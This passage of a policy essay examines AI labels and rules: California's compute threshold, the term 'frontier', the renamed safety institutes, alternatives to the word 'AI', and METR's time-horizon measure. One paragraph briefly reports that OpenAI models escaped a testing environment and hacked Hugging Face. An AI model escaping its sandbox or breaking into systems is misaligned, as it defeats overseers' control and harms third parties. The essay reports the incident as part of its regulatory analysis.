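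A training run at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million, assuming a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The run would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. Its cost is of the same order of magnitude as New York's original test of $100 million. A run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

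In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded 10²⁶ operations. It expected the other major companies to pass that threshold soon. Anthropic had seemed to be moving toward it in March, when Willison (2025) reproduced a company statement that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below 10²⁶ operations but that future models would be much bigger.

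*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reported on 4 December that most of the Claude models released that year had still taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities. Outsiders had typically guessed too high. Kaplan's figure can be compared with California's threshold because it includes training after the first stage, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong. One reply on the forum guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, were exceptions and had used more than 10²⁶ operations.

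So some models were at the frontier in the ordinary sense, which means among the most capable that anyone had built, without being "frontier models" in Californian law. Nobody had to cheat for this to happen. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warned that a fixed line would drift away from the capability it was meant to capture, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every h months, then after t months a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations needs only

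10²⁶ / 2^(t/h).

With the foundation's figure of 16 months, three years would reduce this to about 2 × 10²⁵. Some researchers have estimated eight months for language models, which would reduce it to about 4 × 10²⁴, below even the European threshold.

A sharp threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. A company that had planned a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could cut it by 5%, lose very little capability and release a model that doesn't legally count as frontier. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and a company trying to do so would be unlikely to publish the figures.

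The forum post also concludes that proposals for international agreements face serious problems if they rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. The analogy between chips and uranium likewise holds only as long as dangerous systems need a large number of chips.

### Which rules still apply below the line

Suppose Anthropic releases a very capable Claude model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. SB 53 requires a safety framework for frontier models and a transparency report for each new one, but neither requirement would apply to this model because it falls below the law's compute threshold. If Anthropic has trained another model above the threshold, it is still a frontier developer. It must keep its framework for that model, and the law still protects its employees as whistleblowers.

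European law would cover the smaller model if Anthropic offered it there, because 5 × 10²⁵ exceeds the threshold for presumed systemic risk. Laws that don't mention compute would also apply. A lender that used the model to refuse loans would have to obey fair-lending law, and anyone who used it to break into a computer would still be committing a crime. Most of these laws are enforced after somebody has been harmed, whereas SB 53 is meant to reveal risks earlier. Anthropic might also promise to publish a safety report voluntarily, but it could withdraw that promise more easily than it could escape a legal requirement.

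Exceeding the threshold for the number of operations doesn't guarantee coverage either. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The number of operations may have been irrelevant, because the statute separately defines a "critical safety incident". Most of that definition concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody can easily fall outside it. After the hack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

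California has two ways to fix the compute threshold. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and can recommend changes, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The state could also rely less on the label. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November that include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training and after release, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, and a universal standard would cost a small company proportionally more than a large one.

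Lowering the threshold has the same drawback. In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, attacked a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic and that would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his question, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", and his warning that the bill would eventually reach most of Silicon Valley. This is a metalinguistic negotiation over which companies "frontier" should cover. His worry about start-ups is reasonable if $14 million is enough to cross the threshold. But Kaplan's figures suggest that a threshold of 10²⁶ excludes some of the leading models, so no single compute threshold will include all of those models and exclude every start-up. A revenue test like California's protects small firms at any compute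 level, but it misses a small firm with a dangerous model.

*Pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, might track capability more closely than the number of computing operations. Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure. A more efficient model would have a lower loss for the same amount of computing, so a limit on loss would cover it where a limit on operations would not. But a model could become much more dangerous during reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, without any change in its pretraining loss.

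### Should anyone say "frontier"?

In *The harms of terminology* (2024), Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh argues that "frontier" recalls the settlement of the American West, when newcomers treated land as empty although people already lived there. In Helfrich's view, the metaphor makes companies look better than they should when they collect other people's writing and pictures as if nobody owned them. Helfrich also distrusts the word because AI companies promoted it in 2023, and fears that it draws attention away from present harm and towards hypothetical future dangers.

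The companies did promote the term, and four of them named their industry body the Frontier Model Forum. No experiment appears to have tested whether lawmakers who hear "frontier" think of settlers, or of anything beyond "the latest". Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines are evidence against the fear of distraction, at least among the public.

Defenders of the term reply that the law needs some name for the most capable models. A rule meant for a system that could help design a weapon makes little sense for a spelling checker, and lawyers can't write that rule without distinguishing the two. This is a good argument for having the concept, but the concept could go by another name. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "covered models". The EU's term, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", is clumsy but includes the reason for the rule.

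Apart from its connotation, "frontier" is misleading because it refers to the most advanced systems, which change over time, while California's legal threshold is fixed at 10²⁶ operations. A legislator who knows only that California regulates "frontier models" will probably assume that the law covers whatever is most advanced. The term "covered model" would prompt the legislator to ask which models are covered.

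### Renaming the safety institutes

In 2025 the British and American governments each removed the word "safety" from the name of their AI testing body. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. In June the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The work of the two bodies changed less than their names, and in different ways, but many people took the new names as proof that both governments had given up on safety.

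| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | Tests of leading models, research on losing control of AI | Voluntary agreements with companies, tests for help with cyberattacks and weapons |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse, with the Home Office | Assessments of foreign AI systems, resistance to foreign rules that the government considers burdensome |
| Dropped or reduced | Bias and freedom of speech | Fairness and "responsible AI" |

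The British institute kept studying systems that misbehave on their own after it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. The new name suggests a narrower focus, because "security" usually concerns people who mean harm, while "safety" also includes accidents. Summerfield and colleagues were working there when they published their critique of research on scheming, and in July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

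In the American case, some of the work changed before the name did. In March 2025, three months before the renaming, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to the institute's outside research partners, and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias" in models. The new name can't have caused those changes, and a new administration with different priorities is the more likely cause of both. The renamed centre continued to test models for weaknesses. It found that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than similar American ones, and the Carnegie Endowment used this finding to show that a model below California's compute threshold can still be risky.

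## Ways to repair or replace a label

Someone who thinks "AI" misleads people can drop the term, rename the technology, redefine "AI", split it into several terms, or report a measurement instead. Each remedy could change the sentence "The bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan" in a different way.

| Remedy | The sentence afterwards |
|---|---|
| Drop the word | "The bank's software estimates each applicant's risk of default from past loans and refuses anyone above a set level." |
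| Rename | "The bank uses probabilistic automation to decide who gets a loan." |
| Redefine | "The bank uses AI, as the EU's AI Act defines it, to decide who gets a loan." |
| Split | "The bank uses a credit-scoring system to decide who gets a loan." |
| Measure | "The bank's software refuses 6% of applicants who would have repaid." |

An applicant would probably learn most from the sentence that gives the measurement, but that sentence is the hardest to write. The bank never lends to the people it refuses, so it can't easily find out how many of them would have repaid.

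### Dropping the word

In March 2022 the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law stopped using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Its director, Emily Tucker, wrote in *Artifice and Intelligence* (2022) that "artificial intelligence" now serves mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize". Tucker cites research in which members of the public talked about giving an algorithm "good data" but didn't seem to realise that somebody had built the algorithm. Some thought of prediction software as a kind of divination.

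The centre adopted four rules in place of the words:

1. Describe the technology and how it works as specifically as possible.
2. Point out anything that a company or government has kept secret about it.
3. Name the companies that make and sell it.
4. Attribute actions to the people who build and use it, never to the technology.

The third rule replaces "states use AI to verify the identities of people applying for unemployment benefits" with a sentence that names the company ID.me and the Amazon face-matching software it uses. Someone wrongly denied benefits would then know which companies to ask about.

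The rules suit long reports on particular products. They are much less practical for a headline, or for a statute that must cover future products. Following them also takes knowledge that many writers don't have, though the second rule lets writers say so when the cause is secrecy. The centre still has to write "artificial intelligence" whenever it quotes a law that contains the term. Tucker presents the change as an exercise in intellectual discipline and says it is not meant as a taboo.

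### Renaming, and the evidence from climate and food

The technologist Stefano Quintarelli proposed replacing "AI" with "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI, a joke name meant to make the technology less awe-inspiring. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, object that the new name also has a misleading connotation, because it implies that the research is systematic.

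Researchers have tested new names more thoroughly for climate change. In 2011 the psychologist Jonathon Schuldt and two colleagues published an experiment with 2,267 Americans. Among Republicans, 44.0% agreed that "global warming" was happening, while 60.2% agreed that "climate change" was (about d = 0.36). Democrats gave almost the same answers under both names (86.9% and 86.4%), so the gap between the parties was 43 points with "global warming" and 26 with "climate change". But the "global warming" question also described the world's temperature as "going up", while the "climate change" question described it as "changing". A person who thinks the climate has always fluctuated could consistently reject the first and accept the second.

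Later studies tested whether a more alarming name would make people do more. Danielle Goldwert of New York University and colleagues compared ten terms, including "climate emergency" and "global boiling", in two experiments with 6,132 people. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* reports that 74% of participants were willing to act in the first experiment, which covered 63 countries, and 57% in the second, which covered only the United States. The choice of term made no difference in either experiment. According to The Psychologist, people in the first experiment also read a definition of climate change, which may have reduced any effect of the name.

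A new name can be less effective than a familiar one. The Conversation's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* (2024) describes an experiment in which 5,137 Americans each saw one of five terms. "Climate change" and "global warming" were the most familiar and caused the most concern, while "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" did not increase urgency. With roughly 1,000 people per term, the study could reliably detect effects of about d = 0.12, so it probably didn't miss a large one. The terms had less effect on policy support than on concern. The study, as quoted in Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025), found that political ideology affected concern, urgency and policy support more than the choice of term did.

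An alarming label may also make the people who use it less believable. Green Matters reports that in a 2021 study of news stories on Twitter, the term "climate emergency" made stories seem less credible and less newsworthy, and did not increase engagement.

The evidence on food is harder to interpret. European surveys in the 1990s asked some people about "biotechnology" and others about "genetic engineering", and "biotechnology" generally drew more optimistic answers. But it also covers medicines and brewing, so the two groups may have had different things in mind. In the United States, a federal rule that became mandatory in January 2022 put the word "bioengineered" on food that shoppers knew as "genetically modified". The rule changed both the name and which foods it covered, and the second change was much easier to overlook. At that point the rule exempted highly refined ingredients, such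 as sugar from modified beets, if no modified genetic material was detectable, so a shopper who relied on the new word to avoid modified crops would have missed some of them.

These studies suggest that the label "probabilistic automation" would do little to change how people behave. It might lower concern at first, but perhaps only because few people would know what the term meant.

### Rewriting sentences without mental words

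Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender, who worked on the experiment with 16 invented products, have since written a guide to removing human-like language. Glessmer (2026) summarises its eight categories in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’”*. They cover words that suggest a system thinks, has the products of thought (such as skills), feels emotion, communicates, acts by itself, fills a human role such as tutor, is a person with a name or pronoun, or has a living body. The guide's main rule is to describe what people can use a system to achieve, which Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* calls a "functionality-first principle".

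The suggested replacements vary in how much information they lose.

| Original | Suggested replacement | What the replacement loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Image recognition" | "Image labelling" | Very little |
| "The model shows bias" | "The model reflects bias" | The possibility that developers added bias that wasn't in the data |
| "The model learns" | "The algorithm performs calculations" | The fact that data changes how the model behaves |
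| "ChatGPT assisted students" | "The students used ChatGPT" | The claim that it helped |

"The algorithm performs calculations" is the weakest of these because it is also true of a spreadsheet. "The students used ChatGPT" is better when nobody has checked whether the students benefited. If a trial showed that they did, the writer would need to say so.

In their short version for Tech Policy Press, Bender and Inie concede that such phrases may feel awkward at first, but argue that persistent use can make them normal. They also want writers to say what a system is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". The Associated Press similarly tells journalists in its stylebook to avoid attributing human characteristics to AI systems and not to use gendered pronouns for them.

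Hou found only modest immediate effects from human-like descriptions, so the better argument for these rules is that they can make a sentence more accurate or show who is responsible. Suppose the bank's chatbot has wrongly promised a customer a payment holiday, and an employee has to report it.

| Version | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot hallucinated a payment holiday." | It is short, and engineers can look up research on the problem under that name. | It suggests a cause that nobody has established and leaves out the bank. |
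| "The chatbot produced text describing a payment holiday that the bank doesn't offer." | It is true whatever the cause. | It sounds minor and doesn't mention that a customer relied on the text. |
| "The bank put the chatbot online without testing it on questions about missed payments, and it gave a customer false information." | It identifies who could have prevented the failure, and how. | It takes an investigation to write, and it is unfair if the bank did test the chatbot. |

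The employee could report the false text on the first day and, after someone has checked, add what the bank did or failed to do. Calling the false text a hallucination would help the engineers find similar cases, as long as nobody treated the word as an explanation of the cause.

### Redefining or splitting "AI"

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) redefined "AI system" in 2023. Its 2019 definition had referred to "human-defined objectives", and Congress used almost the same words in the US federal definition. The new version refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and adds "content" to the list of outputs, so it fits chatbots better. The EU's AI Act follows the new version, but American law still has the old one, so two official definitions are in force under nearly the same name.

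Luccioni and LaCroix separate three problems with the label "AI", and a new definition solves at most one of them. It can supply agreed criteria, at least within one law, but it can't stop people from using "AI" for a model one moment and a whole industry the next, or give spam filters and chatbots much in common. Luccioni and LaCroix conclude that if "AI" doesn't refer to a unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern it must fail.

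A broad legal label can work even when it covers very different things. Traffic law governs both bicycles and lorries as "vehicles", and this works largely because most of its detailed duties apply to narrower classes, such as lorries above a certain weight. The same approach could work for AI, and the EU's AI Act already attaches its heaviest duties to particular uses and models.

The Consumer Federation of America (2025) proposes a similar structure with different names. It regards "AI" as a marketing term and would use "automated systems" for the whole group, with more specific names for types such as navigation technology and biometric identification. The privacy organisation EPIC has published the same proposal.

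Splitting a label into narrower ones would help most when people object to several things at once. Luccioni and LaCroix describe protest posters against "AI" that feature killer robots, surveillance cameras and the water that chatbots consume. To respond, a legislator would need a weapons treaty, a privacy law and probably a rule on water use, but couldn't tell from the term "AI" which of these issues a given protester cares about most.

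The drawback is that products don't stay in one category. The same general-purpose model can answer customers' questions, translate letters and help assess loans, so a company could argue that its product belongs in the category with the lightest rules. "Automated system" is even broader than "AI", since it also covers lifts and washing machines. It is also unlikely to reassure people. When Langer and colleagues described software that evaluated an employee, participants trusted it barely more when it was called an "automated system" than when it was called "artificial intelligence".

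### Replacing a category with a measurement

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a number that can do some of the work people want from "AGI". Its *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and times people on most of them. It then fits a curve to the results:

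P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When t = h, the probability of success is 1/2.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the longest would be

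27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 270 hours,

or nearly seven working weeks. A declaration that "AGI has arrived" contains no such prediction. Anyone can compare the 270 hours with the results in November 2027, and people who disagree about AGI can accept the same measurement.

The name "time horizon" is easy to misread as the time an AI system can work alone. In a list of common misreadings, one of the measure's creators at METR (2026) explains that it refers to the human labour a model can replace, and models usually finish the tasks they complete much faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

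A 50% success rate is also too low for much real work. 虎嗅网 reported that GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is 12 hours at 50% reliability but only 70 minutes at 80%, which gives b ≈ 0.59. The same curve would put the 95% horizon at about five minutes. This figure only illustrates the curve's shape, since METR warns that the curve doesn't fit the extremes well. The bank would want far better than 95% reliability before it let a model change customers' accounts unsupervised.

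GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks belonged to which third could delegate some of them safely, but the horizon alone doesn't provide that information.

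A time horizon can look more exact than it is. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend deserves more confidence than any single model's score.

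Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, and METR's researcher estimated one model's horizon for making real coffee at about two minutes. The November tests included work that needs more judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

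Ordinary work inside a company may also be harder than the test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam inferred METR horizons from a separate index of AI capabilities. Even so, a company that planned its staffing from the 27-hour figure could find that AI does much less than it expected.

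A ministry that reads the term "AGI" can at least tell that the question is about breadth of ability. It can learn very little about nursing or teaching from a time horizon measured on software tasks, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Writers can avoid most of the confusion by stating the kind of task and the success rate along with the time horizon.

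### Costs that every remedy shares

All five changes make older research and law harder to use. A student who searches for "probabilistic automation" will miss about seventy years of work on "artificial intelligence". Measurements have the same problem when the test changes. By May 2026, METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on its existing tasks, so it needed longer tasks. Scores on different sets of tasks are not strictly comparable. Giving the old name or test result alongside the new one for a few years would reduce the problem, but would make documents longer.

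While a label is changing, readers may also think the two names refer to different things. Federal agencies have used both "AI" and "Super Intelligence" on their websites. If the bank wrote to applicants about "AI" one year and "credit scoring" the next, some would reasonably assume it had bought new software.

A new word can also acquire the associations of the old one, and philosophers such as Cappelen doubt that anyone can prevent this. After confidence in AI collapsed in the late 1980s, many researchers preferred to call their work "machine learning" or "informatics". Companies later rebranded machine learning as AI, according to an article that Tucker quotes, and by 2022 the Georgetown centre wanted to avoid both terms. Similarly, the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans in 2002 to say "climate change" because it sounded less frightening than "global warming". After two more decades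 of climate news, participants in the 2024 experiment found those two terms the most concerning of the five.
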